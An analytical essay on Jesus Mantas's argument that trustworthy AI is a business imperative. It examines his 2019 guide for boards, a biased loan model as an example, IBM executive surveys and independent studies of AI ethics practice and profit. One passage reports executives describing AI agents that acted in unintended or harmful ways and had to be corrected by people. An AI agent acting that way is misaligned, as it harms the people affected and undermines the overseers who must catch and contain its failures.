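# Jesus Mantas on trustworthy AI as a business imperative

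## Who Jesus Mantas is and what he argues

Jesus B. Mantas is a company board member and retired IBM consulting executive who has made a business argument for ethics in artificial intelligence. He argues that companies should make their AI trustworthy because people do not use systems they distrust and because one public failure can ruin a company's reputation. He made this argument at length in 2019 for corporate board members, and more briefly in 2022 as an IBM spokesman.

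Mantas started in AI in 1991, working on neural networks for speech recognition, according to *Jesus Mantas*, his first-person profile on the site of the conference organiser Concordia. He spent 23 years at IBM, mostly in what is now IBM Consulting. He ran its Latin American business and its outsourcing arm, then its strategy and acquisitions, and finally Business Transformation Services, a $9 billion business according to Biogen's *Board of Directors* page and a $10 billion one according to IFF's *2026 Proxy Statement*. Biogen and Mantas both date his retirement to 2025, and IFF described him as recently retired when it appointed him to its board that July. He now chairs the compensation committee at Biogen, a biotechnology company, and sits on the board of IFF, which makes flavours and fragrances. He is also a director of the National Association of Corporate Directors, according to NACD's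 *Jesus Mantas* page, and the association published his 2019 article.

Mantas was one of the first 40 members of the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council, and Global Data Innovation's *Jesús Mantas*, a speaker biography, credits him with leading its first definition of AI governance in the boardroom. In 2019 he was also responsible for the IBM Institute for Business Value, the company's research unit, according to Webit's *Jesus Mantas*, so when he cites its surveys he is citing his own department. IBM also has an AI ethics board, an internal committee that reviews uses of AI and sets policy, but the biographies from Biogen, IFF, NACD and Concordia do not list him as a member.

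### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthy AI is AI that deserves trust. IBM lists five requirements for it: explainability (people can find out why a system reached a result), fairness between groups, robustness against errors and attacks, transparency about how the company built and uses the system, and privacy. Trust itself is people's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it.

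People can trust a program that doesn't deserve it, or distrust one that does. A radiologist may ignore an accurate program because she has never worked with one, while a loan officer may rely for years on a program without noticing that it marks down older applicants. Mantas tends to use "trust" for both people's confidence in a program and whether the program deserves it, which causes problems later in his argument.

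### The argument of 2019

His fullest text is *Intelligent Approaches to AI* (2019), a guide for directors written for the magazine NACD Directorship. The argument is spread throughout the guide rather than set out step by step.

Mantas starts from the fact that AI learns. Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so if it goes wrong, the fault lies with the developer. An AI system works out its own rules from data and may keep changing them, so people cannot always tell why it reached a conclusion. Blame is also harder to assign, since the fault could lie with the data, the training process or the people who did the training. Mantas slightly overemphasizes continuous change, since many business systems stop learning when their developers release them. These systems are still hard to explain because what they learned is stored in a huge number of numerical weights, not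 as written rules.

Opacity matters more as the stakes rise. A user is mildly annoyed if a photo app puts the wrong name to a face, but an applicant may lose a lot if a bank refuses them credit on a biased judgement. For critical uses, Mantas wants a company to have confidence in the data, the training method and the reasons behind each conclusion. He also wants it to be able to check those conclusions against the algorithm's purpose, and every step against its own ethical standards. These demands apply to the system and its makers, so they concern trustworthiness.

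Mantas also argues that investment in AI brings no return if employees have not learned to work with it, because they "won't trust it and therefore won't use it". He wants staff to become "data-first", which means looking at the system's recommendation and then applying their own experience to it. To overcome reluctance, he proposes a change management programme of training, new skills and attention to culture. He suggests that it draw on behavioural economics and choice architecture, which is the practice of arranging options so that people tend to pick a particular one.

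To support this, he writes that many studies show that "performance is best when both people and AI work together", and he points to radiologists assessing lesions and insurance staff detecting fraud. He names none of the studies, and the claim has not held up well as a general rule. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was stronger. By that second measure, they tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Adding AI helped when people were stronger, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was stronger, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments.

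Mantas's own examples are nearly all decisions, a kind of task on which combinations of people and AI did poorly. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it probably now outperforms people in more cases. Mantas also wants to keep people involved because they "represent and enforce the company's values and ethics", and the meta-analysis doesn't undermine that reason. But a company that keeps a person in the loop for ethical reasons may have to accept somewhat less accurate decisions, while his article presents the arrangement as better in every respect.

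Mantas next argues that good use of AI can strengthen a brand, but "a single misstep could destroy its reputation in record time". His evidence is thin. He cites an unnamed study in which losses linked to reputation rose 461 percent between 2011 and 2016. Without a starting figure, a director can learn little from this about the size of the risk. The study also covers reputational losses in general, with no separate count for AI.

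Finally, he says that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, so companies have to govern their own AI, with board oversight, before the law requires it. He reports that eight in ten directors thought AI's ethical questions were a matter for the board, but only 45 percent felt fully prepared to oversee them.

Boards do not seem to have caught up since. Sharma (2026), in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, argues that they are handing decisions to AI agents, systems that act on their own, while keeping forms of governance designed for human judgement. The Corner's *AI being integrated slowly into board agendas, according to IESE study* reports that in a 2026 survey of directors by the business school IESE, 15 percent said their board discussed AI at every meeting and 36 percent said only once a year. IESE's own summary, *More than half of boards of directors have yet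 to see significant...* (2026), adds that 55 percent saw no significant business value from AI yet. That figure does not show the cause, which could be distrust, as Mantas might argue, or poor data, a badly chosen project or impatience.

### The loan example

Mantas uses the example of a lender that trains an AI on its past applications to show how bias gets into a system. Some age groups had low approval rates in those applications. The system finds this correlation, turns it into a statistical rule, and then puts everyone in those groups at a disadvantage.

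Suppose loan officers approved 70 of every 100 applicants in their forties and 30 of every 100 in their late sixties, although the two groups had similar incomes and debts. The lender then trains a program to predict the officers' decisions. The program is judged only by how well it matches those decisions, so it scores better if it also marks people down for being old. Removing applicants' ages from the data may not help much, since a pension or a long credit history roughly indicates age.

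The program's data doesn't show whether the older applicants would have repaid. The records might reflect prejudice or a real difference in risk that the officers had noticed, and approval rates alone can't show which. A lender would need repayment data to find out, and it has none for the people it refused.

Mantas adds that a system can be biased even when its data set is perfectly balanced between age groups, if a handful of people trained it and their habits of approving or rejecting went into it. So a lender that checks only whether each group appears often enough in its data will miss the problem.

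### What he asks of boards

Most of the article is organized into six themes for discussion, five of which have a list of questions for management. The table gives a shortened version of one question from each list.

| Theme | Why Mantas includes it | A question for management |
|---|---|---|
| Business strategy | A rival's AI can upset a market; one delivery company's AI already reroutes parcels around storms | Where and why are competitors using AI, and what if they succeed? |
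| Culture | AI brings no return unless employees accept it and gain new skills | What plans cover the workers whose roles AI is most likely to affect? |
| Reporting and controls | AI can examine every transaction where auditors used to take samples, and it needs controls of its own | How much does management know about all current and planned uses of AI? |
| New and emerging risks | Attackers can fool a system with tiny changes to its inputs; bias can creep in unseen | Is there a documented risk analysis for operations, finance, reputation and security? |
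| Ethics and trust | Ethical standards have to come before a product's release | Does the company use enough AI to need an ethics advisory board? |
| Governance | Board committees should oversee internal AI policies and follow new regulation | None; he suggests adding AI to the yearly review of ethics and conduct guidelines |

These are sensible questions, and a director with no technical training could ask any of them. Most are about whether a plan, map or document exists. None requires management to report a measured result, such as the approval rate for each age group, which would expose the biased lender in his own example. A company could answer nearly all of them to a board's satisfaction while its loan program kept refusing pensioners.

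Mantas suggests that boards create a separate technology committee, because audit and risk committees usually have full agendas and may lack directors who know the technology. His model is the Spanish bank BBVA, where Sunir Kapoor, a director with a background in information technology, helped the board create a technology and cybersecurity committee. The committee, made up mostly of independent directors, questions the bank's heads of information technology, security and data, reviews threats, attacks and the lessons from them, and helps the other committees understand the subject. From time to time it also looks closely at the bank's use of AI for unintended consequences. Mantas consulted Kapoor for the article, so this account comes from one of the committee's founders. It includes no case in which the committee stopped or changed a system.

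### Empathic AI and the 2022 statement

Mantas took a more hopeful tone in another 2019 piece, a World Economic Forum essay titled *Empathic AI could be the next stage in human evolution*. He wrote that tools have long extended people's natural abilities but have done little for the "emotional brain", which he says controls empathy. He argued that AI could change that if its designers make it more empathic and centred on people. His article for directors gives the example of a car that notices when its driver is exhausted or distressed and persuades him to pull over.

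This kind of empathy can also win trust whether or not the system is any good. According to Aulbach (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy*, the field has taken up empathic AI in order "to create more trust, acceptance and attachment". *In praise of empathic AI* describes a study of medical questions from an internet forum in which health professionals rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of verified physicians. They also rated its diagnoses higher, so the good impression may have been deserved. But the raters were not the patients, and ChatGPT could just as easily have been warm while giving a wrong diagnosis.

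By April 2022 Mantas was speaking for IBM. In a press release carried by AIwire as *Responsibility for AI Ethics Shifts from Tech Silo to Broader Executive Champions* (2022), he said that a new study by the company's research institute showed trustworthy AI to be "a business imperative and a societal expectation, not just a compliance issue". The study surveyed executives, so it can show that many of them regard AI ethics as good business, but not that they are right. A "societal expectation" is also weaker than a duty, because it depends on what other people want from a company, which could change.

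Mantas's argument was also IBM's. The podcast Smart Talks with IBM introduced another of the company's consultants with the words "no longer just a compliance issue, but a business imperative". In Spain, the head of IBM Consulting, Ana Gobernado, told directors that ethics-centred companies "increase their performance and competitive edge", according to Esade, a business school that wrote a handbook for boards with IBM. The handbook also urges boards to prepare for increasingly demanding regulation, whereas in 2019 Mantas had stressed how far the law lagged behind.

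He has since taken other roles related to the subject. He is a trustee of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds ethical uses of AI, and he helps govern the directors' association he wrote for in 2019. Nothing in these roles suggests that he has changed his mind, but they are weak evidence of what he would argue today.

### Does the argument hold together?

The first problem with the argument is the step about adoption. People use a system when they trust it, so a company profits from their trust, which it can raise without changing the system. Mantas's own remedies for reluctant staff, training and choice architecture, would work about as well at getting employees to use a bad system as a good one.

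The loan example strengthens this objection, because the program would easily pass a test of trust among employees. It learned from the lender's own officers, so its recommendations mostly agree with theirs, and they have every reason to find it sensible and will use it. The applicants it treats unfairly have no say in whether the lender adopts it and may never learn that it exists.

In the step about reputation, Mantas answers that a company that only looks trustworthy is exposed, because the truth may come out. He asks directors to imagine the damage to a lender's brand "if it were discovered" that bias lay behind its refusals. But the lender suffers this damage only if the bias is discovered, while the applicant is harmed as soon as the loan is refused.

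A little algebra shows how much depends on it. Let *c* be the cost of finding and removing the bias, *p* the probability that outsiders discover it, *L* the loss if they do, and *g* whatever the company gains in extra use from having a fairer system. A lender that cares only about money will pay for the repair when

*c* < *g* + *pL*.

If *g* is zero, the repair costs $5 million and a scandal would cost $100 million, the lender should pay for the repair only if it puts the chance of discovery, *p*, above 5 percent. Mantas began by saying that nobody can easily see why an AI system decides as it does, which makes *p* small. A refused applicant sees only one refusal, and would need figures on thousands of others to recognise a pattern. He also says the law is behind, which leaves fewer inspectors and disclosure rules to reveal it. Two of his premises therefore weaken a third, and the business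 case is weakest where there is no regulation, which is where he most needs it.

Mantas is still probably right about a well-known bank that the press watches closely, because such a bank has a high *L* and a fairly large *p*. Writers who share his view have also seen the danger, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) warns boards against treating trust as "a communications issue rather than an operating principle".

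Immanuel Kant raised an older objection to reasons of this type in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He described a shopkeeper who never overcharges a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. If cheating ever paid better, the shopkeeper would have no reason left to be fair. A company that makes its AI fair because fairness pays is in the same position, and it loses that reason when the people harmed are few or poor, or have nowhere else to go.

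Mantas also makes an ethical argument that does not depend on profit. He says algorithms supply mathematically optimal answers, which are not good enough when decisions affect people, because "we live in a world of ethical answers". This would bind a company whether or not it made money, so it is the reply he needs to Kant's objection. His contrast between mathematics and ethics is loose, since an answer is optimal only for a particular goal, and people choose the goal. A lender can tell its program to predict past approvals, or to predict repayment under the condition that equally reliable borrowers have the same chance of approval at any age. Both programs optimise, and the lender makes the ethical decision when it chooses between them.

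He says less about whose ethics should decide. He mentions guidelines from a European Commission expert group and principles from the World Economic Forum, but his questions for boards begin with the company's own values and mission statement. He illustrates the moral claim with a self-driving car programmed to make the mathematically optimal choice of who dies in an unavoidable crash, but then returns to the market by asking whether any of us would buy one. The article includes no case where the ethical answer loses the company money and the company ought to give it anyway.

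## What executives say and what their companies do

Mantas called trustworthy AI a business imperative in 2022 while presenting a survey of executives. Most said their companies had endorsed principles for ethical AI, but few said their companies had put them into practice. IBM calls this the intention-action gap, a term it took from the World Economic Forum. The gap matters for his argument because executives who really believed that ethics was good for business would have a strong reason to close it.

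Most of the figures come from three surveys that the IBM Institute for Business Value ran with the research firm Oxford Economics. Goehring, Rossi and Zaharchuk published the 2018 results in *Advancing AI ethics beyond compliance* (2020). The institute published the 2021 results in *AI ethics in action* (2022) and the 2025 results in *The AI ethics trust engine* (2025). IBM sells AI and advice on governing it, so it benefits if executives worry that they are behind.

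| Survey | Who answered | Where | Chiefly accountable for AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | 1,250 directors, chief executives, other senior executives and government policy officials | More than 26 countries, 20 industries | A non-technical executive: 15% |
| May to July 2021 | 1,200 people in 16 roles, mostly executives but also AI professionals | 22 countries, more than 22 industries | A non-technical executive: 80% |
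| 2025 | 915 executives in more than 19 job functions | 19 countries, 18 industries | An AI ethics board: 19%; the board of directors: 16%; risk and compliance: 13% |

### Principles and practices

In 2021 IBM asked about seven principles from a European Commission expert group: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Depending on the principle, 50 to 59 percent of organisations had endorsed it, but only 13 to 26 percent had turned it into working procedures, tools and responsibilities. The averages across all seven were 56 percent and 18 percent. Fewer than 20 percent of executives strongly agreed that their organisation's practices matched or exceeded its stated principles.

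Endorsing a principle takes almost no effort. To operationalise fairness, the lender in Mantas's loan example would need someone who compares approval rates by age, looks for repayment data and has the power to withdraw the program. The executives also judged for themselves what counted as operationalising, so one may have meant this kind of check and another a form that nobody reviewed.

In 2025, IBM asked more concrete questions about particular practices. The most common was having stated AI ethics principles, which 43 percent of executives reported. Forty percent reported a process for assessing and auditing high-risk AI projects, 37 percent an inventory of AI projects under way or in use, and 34 percent ethics training for employees. Thirty percent reported impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people, and 26 percent reported ethics ambassadors, who work inside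 business units and train their colleagues. All these figures include partial adoption, so the share of companies with a practice fully in place is probably lower.

The surveys don't form a reliable series. In 2021, 48 percent of respondents reported a risk assessment and review process for high-risk projects, compared with 40 percent in 2025. Companies probably did not abandon their reviews while using far more AI. The 2021 question was about general business ethics procedures that companies had extended to AI, and the 2025 question was about procedures specific to AI.

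In 2025, 53 percent of executives also said the bodies that govern AI ethics in their organisations were ineffective. IBM suggests this is because companies give the job to one department when it needs many. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. A committee could also be ineffective because it cannot stop a project or meets after the decision has been made.

Another 62 percent reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values. This is a problem for the view that the two coincide, but it is not necessarily a bad sign. Executives at a company where nobody ever raises an ethical objection would report no tension, and the biased lender might well be such a company. Still, most executives seem to find that ethics and profit conflict fairly often, at least in the short run.

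The executives gave practical reasons for being behind. Sixty-seven percent struggled to find skilled staff, and 60 percent named a lack of money as a key obstacle. But executives set their companies' budgets, so a lack of money for ethics partly reflects their own priorities.

### Who is accountable

IBM gave the most publicity to a change in who is accountable for AI ethics. In 2018, when it asked executives to choose the one executive who was accountable, only 15 percent picked a non-technical role. By 2021, 80 percent did, and chief executives were the most common choice, at 28 percent.

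IBM changed the list of answers between 2018 and 2021. Privacy officers, for example, got 8 percent in 2021 but were not in the 2018 data. New answers cannot explain the whole rise, however. Chief executives, board members, general counsels, and risk and compliance officers appear in both years' data, and their combined share went from 11 percent to 54 percent. A different mix of job titles among the respondents could also have contributed, but only a very different mix could produce a change that large.

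*The CEO's guide to generative AI*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, reports that 80 percent of executives say business leaders "should be primarily accountable for AI ethics". If this is the 2021 figure, IBM has changed it from a report of who is accountable to an opinion about who should be.

A similar problem affects the figures on readiness. The share of chief executives who said they were prepared to act on AI ethics rose from 20 percent in 2018 to 79 percent in 2021, and the share of directors rose from 45 to 71 percent. But Goehring and colleagues describe the 45 percent as directors who felt "fully prepared", as did Mantas when he reported the figure to boards in 2019. The 2022 report drops the word "fully". If IBM included less confident answers the second time, some of the improvement is not real. Respondents also seem to have called themselves prepared without having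 done much, since in 2021 the average principle was in operation at 18 percent of organisations.

By 2025, answers on accountability were more spread out. Nineteen percent of respondents named AI ethics boards, 16 percent named boards of directors and 13 percent named risk and compliance departments. The report gives no figure for chief executives. Companies may have moved accountability to committees, or respondents may have chosen ethics boards once the survey offered them as an option.

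### Accountability without control

Naming someone as accountable does little good if that person can't see or stop the systems. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies between January and April 2026 (IBM, 2026). Two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Seventy percent said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, and 77 percent said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it.

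These executives reported an average of 54 incidents in the past year in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it. They classed 17 percent of these, or about nine per organisation, as severe, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. The true number may be higher, because an executive who cannot track all the systems will not hear of all their failures. But technology chiefs have a motive to stress their lack of control, because it supports a request for more authority and a larger budget.

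In October, IBM (2026) released a separate survey that covered events as well as opinions. The polling firm Censuswide had questioned 3,221 executives in September, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026). Eighty percent said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Of those organisations, 40 percent changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

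Executives can more easily remember whether a policy changed than judge whether practices match principles, so this is better evidence of a gap than the 2021 question. It still overstates the problem somewhat, because some incidents call for repairing one system, not changing the policy.

In the same survey, 98 percent said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When IBM asked who was responsible if an AI agent caused harm, the most common answer, given by only 17 percent, was the chief information or technology officer. Boards seem to have accepted responsibility for AI risk in general without settling who answers for a particular failure. Only 37 percent had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their governance could cost them. Without one, a board doesn't know how much it stands to lose, so it can't do the calculation that Mantas's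 argument about reputation depends on.

### How much the answers depend on the question

All these figures are self-reported, and small changes in how IBM counts answers can reverse the impression they give. IBM's Latin American press release on the 2021 survey, *88% de los líderes de América Latina reconoce la importancia* (2022), reports that 66 percent of Latin American executives said their organisation's practices matched or exceeded its principles, compared with 71 percent in Japan and 81 percent in North America. Yet it gives a global average of under 20 percent.

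These numbers very probably measure different things. In IBM's 2025 sample, 15 percent of respondents were from North America, 10 percent from Latin America and 5 percent from Japan. If the 2021 sample had a similar mix, those three regions would have brought the global figure to 22 percent even if nobody elsewhere had agreed.

The regional figures probably count everyone who agreed, while the global figure counts only those who strongly agreed. The release doesn't confirm this, and its subtitle describes the 66 percent as "muy de acuerdo" (strongly in agreement), though the main text says only that they affirmed it. Whoever wrote the subtitle may have mixed up the two measures.

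If that explanation is right, the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers IBM counts as agreement. IBM announced that fewer than one in five executives in these regions strongly agree that their companies live up to their principles. It could have announced instead that most think their companies do, but the lower figure makes a better case for buying help. Both statements could be true, and a refused loan applicant would learn little about the lender from either.

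Regional averages can also come from small samples. Goehring and colleagues found in 2018 that only 15 percent of Latin American executives considered AI ethics significantly important to their organisation, but fewer than 20 people from the region had answered. In 2021, 88 percent of the region's executives called AI ethics important. Some of that increase may be real, but the 15 percent in the earlier survey was only two or three people.

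Executives can be wrong about their own companies, too. In 2025, 49 percent reported fully transparent AI decision-making, but only 37 percent had at least partly adopted an inventory of their AI projects. So at least 12 percent claimed full transparency without even a partial inventory. If executives overstate their companies' progress in this way, the real gap is wider than the reported one. Those who want a larger ethics budget might understate progress instead, but someone answering for a whole company probably has more reason to overstate it.

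### Evidence from outside IBM

Instead of relying on self-report, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what companies publish. For *Unmitigated?*, they collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They searched the documents for passages about AI, used a language model to code whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and had people check every classification. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed or was relevant, not describe a response.

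Even by this low standard, 32 percent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the share is 62 percent among the largest 1,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 54 to 70. This implies about 65 percent for companies ranked 101 to 1,000, so public acknowledgement is much less common outside the top 100.

That is hard to reconcile with IBM's finding that more than half of organisations had publicly endorsed common principles of AI ethics by 2021. Half the organisations in IBM's sample had revenues below $3 billion, and smaller companies generally publish less about AI, judging by the drop below the top 100. A company can endorse fairness without mentioning discrimination as a risk, which would explain part of the difference. Some executives probably also counted an internal or vague statement as a public endorsement.

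The companies that acknowledged risks did not choose them mainly by importance. Saeri and colleagues compared the documents with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if their sector was more vulnerable to it, but even those in sectors the experts called extremely vulnerable usually left it out. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

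What companies disclose is an imperfect measure of what they do. A bank could manage a risk carefully without disclosing it, or describe the risk in an annual report on a lawyer's advice and do nothing about it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample fund the research group, although Saeri and colleagues say that none of them influenced the data or analysis. A large company would not have wanted this result, which is some reason to doubt that the funding shaped it.

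More disclosure would not necessarily mean more practice either. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) reports that passages about AI in corporate filings became 6.3 times as frequent between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI in actual use became only 3.3 times as frequent. The share of AI passages that described actual use therefore fell by almost half. These filings concern AI in general and contain little about ethics, but they show how far corporate talk can exceed practice, even in formal documents.

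In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025 and found a similar pattern. Practitioners knew more about responsible AI, companies had made the work more professional, and more teams were using toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still had limited training, uneven support from their organisations and too few tools suited to their everyday work. About 80 percent of the papers included practitioners from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, so they are independent of IBM but not of the industry.

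*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how ethics staff at technology companies work with weak organisational support. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at such companies, and on observations of talks and workshops. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff and agreed with their aims. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened to delay a product, because product managers controlled the time and the budget, and senior managers had set the launch date. Ethics staff could advise a team but generally could not order changes. One former ethics worker said no vice president would defend blocking "somebody's product launch because there's some ethical issue".

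Teams at the companies often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that the staff relied on in place of formal authority, and one intern had three bosses in three months. People who objected loudly risked their careers, and many felt the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups. Some learned to avoid the words "ethics" and "fairness" and instead offered to help make a better product.

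Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, which happens when employees don't follow a company's official policies or the policies don't achieve their purpose. An executive may see only the policy. The researchers also interviewed a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. If he had filled in a survey like IBM's, he would presumably have reported that the company's practice matched its principles.

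Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. Banks and insurers, which are used to regulators inspecting their models, may also give their risk staff more power than software companies give their ethics teams.

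In an interview that bears directly on Mantas's argument, a doctoral student described interning at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His job was to measure whether slowing down its AI products would make them more responsible. To persuade managers, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by slowing them down. He could not remember seeing evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept putting engagement first.

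## Whether ethics spending goes with profit and adoption

The doctoral student's managers would have slowed their products down if his team had shown that doing so was profitable. IBM has tried to supply such proof, first with executives' opinions in its 2022 report and then with a profit figure in its 2025 report. Mantas's argument also depends on a link between trust in AI and use of it, which researchers outside IBM have measured.

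### The return in the 2022 report

In 2022 the IBM Institute for Business Value reported that 75 percent of executives saw ethics as a way to stand out from competitors. A similar share said they considered it when choosing suppliers and partners, and more than half said they would pay more to companies they thought ethical. An executive who prefers ethical suppliers may still sign with the cheapest one, and IBM did not compare these opinions and intentions with actual contracts.

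In the same report, IBM compared companies' return on investment (ROI), the gain from a project relative to its cost, on their AI projects. Companies that considered AI important to their strategy earned twice the ROI of those that considered it less important. This figure has nothing to do with ethics. A company that builds its strategy on AI presumably hires better people for it and chooses its projects with more care. IBM adds that such correlations "are not necessarily causal, of course", but warns companies not to steer away from where the market is going.

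IBM had the data for a better comparison. It sorted companies into four groups by how they rated the importance of AI and of AI ethics. Two groups rated AI highly but differed on ethics, so comparing their returns would have held the importance of AI roughly constant. IBM calls it "unsustainable" to value AI without valuing its ethics, but gives no ROI for the companies in that group.

IBM found that companies that gave AI ethics more importance also reported more trust from customers and employees. Executives supplied both answers, and neither customers nor employees confirmed them. More than 67 percent of the organisations that rated both AI and its ethics as important also said they outperformed their peers in sustainability, social responsibility and diversity. Some of them must be right, but executives who think well of their company tend to rate it highly in every respect, and that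 alone could produce a link between ethics and trust in a survey.

### A 30 percent difference in profit

The IBM Institute for Business Value made a much stronger claim in 2025. It divided companies into four groups by the share of their AI budget they spent on ethics, counting training, tools, staff, consultants and research. Companies that spent 10 percent or more credited AI with about 30 percent more operating profit than companies that spent 5 percent or less. The institute averaged this difference over two years.

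The 30 percent is a relative difference. Executives estimated how much AI had changed their business unit's operating profit, and IBM compared the average answers. If the average were, for example, 7.8 percent among the highest spenders and 6.0 percent among the lowest, the first would be 30 percent larger, but the difference would be only 1.8 percentage points. For a unit with $100 million in operating profit, AI would have added $7.8 million instead of $6 million. IBM's chart of the results stops at 9 percent, so the real difference can't be much more than two points.

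Whether an extra $1.8 million is worthwhile depends on what the extra ethics work costs. For a unit with a $20 million AI budget, raising the ethics share from 5 to 10 percent costs $1 million. With a $50 million budget, it costs $2.5 million, and the unit loses money on the increase unless its profit figure already accounts for the expense. IBM reports ethics spending only as a share of the AI budget, so readers can't do this calculation for the surveyed companies.

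In the notes on method at the end of the report, IBM calls the profit comparison an "initial assessment" and a "descriptive analysis". This is more cautious than the opening pages, which are headed "How trustworthy AI drives business performance". IBM compared averages, and the notes mention no adjustment for a company's size, its industry or how much AI it uses. IBM did run a regression, which can estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant, but used it to examine whether companies that had cut their regulatory costs through ethics programmes also perceived a higher overall return from AI.

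IBM concedes in the main text that ethics spending explains "only a relatively modest portion" of AI's benefit. It says the effect is still statistically significant "when isolated", but the notes don't explain how IBM isolated it. IBM says the effect is most likely linked to AI maturity, or how far a company has come in building and using AI. The concession is more believable than the headline, since a company's profit from AI must depend mostly on what the AI does.

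Some of IBM's other figures are even weaker. IBM asked executives how much certain measures had "improved due to AI ethics" over the previous 12 months, and they reported gains of 22 percent in customer satisfaction and 19 percent in AI adoption. The question presupposes that the measures improved and that AI ethics was the cause. Very few executives could know what would have happened without the ethics work, which they would need to know to answer properly.

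IBM also treats rising budgets as a sign that spending on ethics is profitable. Companies had projected that they would spend 4.3 percent of their 2024 AI budgets on ethics, and they spent 7 percent. But the two figures come from separate surveys, so different companies may have answered. Those that did raise their budgets could also have been preparing for new laws. IBM says that one group's high expected profits validate its theory of ethics investment, but those profits are the group's own forecasts for 2027.

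### Other explanations for the gap

AI maturity could account for the whole difference in profit. A company with mature AI earns more from it and may also spend more on ethics, because it has more systems to check and more at stake if they fail. Statisticians call this confounding, when a third factor affects two others and makes one appear to cause the other.

Differences in maturity could produce the 30 percent gap even if ethics spending had no effect on profits. For example, AI might add 9 percent to profits at mature companies and 5 percent at immature ones, whatever they spend on ethics. If 70 percent of the highest spenders were mature but only 25 percent of the lowest spenders were, the average gain would be 7.8 percent for the highest spenders and 6.0 percent for the lowest.

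The first half of this explanation has independent support. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, used a nationally representative survey and found that firms using AI more broadly also performed better commercially. It is less certain that those firms devote a larger share of their AI budgets to ethics. An ethics team has some fixed costs, so it might take a smaller share of a large budget than of a small one. In that case, differences in maturity would make ethics spending look less beneficial than it is, rather than more.

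Profit from AI could also lead companies to spend more on ethics. A company whose AI makes money can afford an ethics team, and one whose AI loses money will probably cut that team before it cuts the engineers. The executives IBM surveyed reported spending and profit in the same questionnaire, so their answers can't show which came first.

A randomised trial would separate these explanations. A bank with 40 regional lending units could introduce bias testing and staff training in 20 randomly chosen units a year before the other 20. Random selection would make the two groups about equally mature on average, and the bank could take profits from its accounts instead of asking managers to estimate them. The trial would provide little evidence about scandals, which are rare and damage the whole bank at once. To study scandals, researchers could compare companies just above and just below the size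 at which a law starts to require ethics measures. A cheaper improvement would be to follow the same companies for several years and check whether profits rise after ethics spending does.

### Three routes from ethics to profit

IBM's idea of how ethics could produce profit comes from *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023), a paper by two researchers at the University of Notre Dame and three at IBM. It describes three routes. The economic route covers direct gains such as new customers, avoided fines and cheaper capital. The reputational route depends on the trust of customers, employees, investors and governments, which may later lead to financial gains. In the capability route, a company that builds tools and skills for ethics can use them again for other purposes.

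In simplified form, their formula is

ROI = (*E* + *R* + *K* − *I*) / *I*,

where *E*, *R* and *K* are the economic, reputational and capability returns, discounted because money next year is worth less than money now, and *I* is the total investment.

They illustrate it with an invented company that has revenues of $100 million and pays $1 million for a platform to manage AI risks. The platform saves it from a $6 million fine in the second year, a saving with a present value of $5.4 million, so the ROI is 440 percent. Good press coverage worth another $450,000 raises this to 485 percent. The company then spends $300,000 more to use the platform for software testing as well, which saves $450,000. Its net gain rises to $5 million, but the ROI falls to 385 percent because the investment is larger.

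The example assumes that the company would certainly have paid the fine. If the chance was only 10 percent, the expected saving is $540,000, and the company loses almost half its money when the avoided fine is the only benefit counted. It breaks even at about 19 percent. The result depends on the probability of getting caught, as the lender's decision about repairing its biased program did, and on the size of the fine. The 2025 IBM report mentions a Berlin bank that paid €300,000 for automatically rejecting a credit application without the transparency that European privacy law requires. Avoiding a fine of that size would cover only about a third of the platform's cost.

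Another difficulty is that payments from customers attracted by a good reputation can be counted twice, as both reputational and economic returns. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation, that their framework "is not backed by data". It is useful as a list of places to look for a return, but it can't show that a company will find one.

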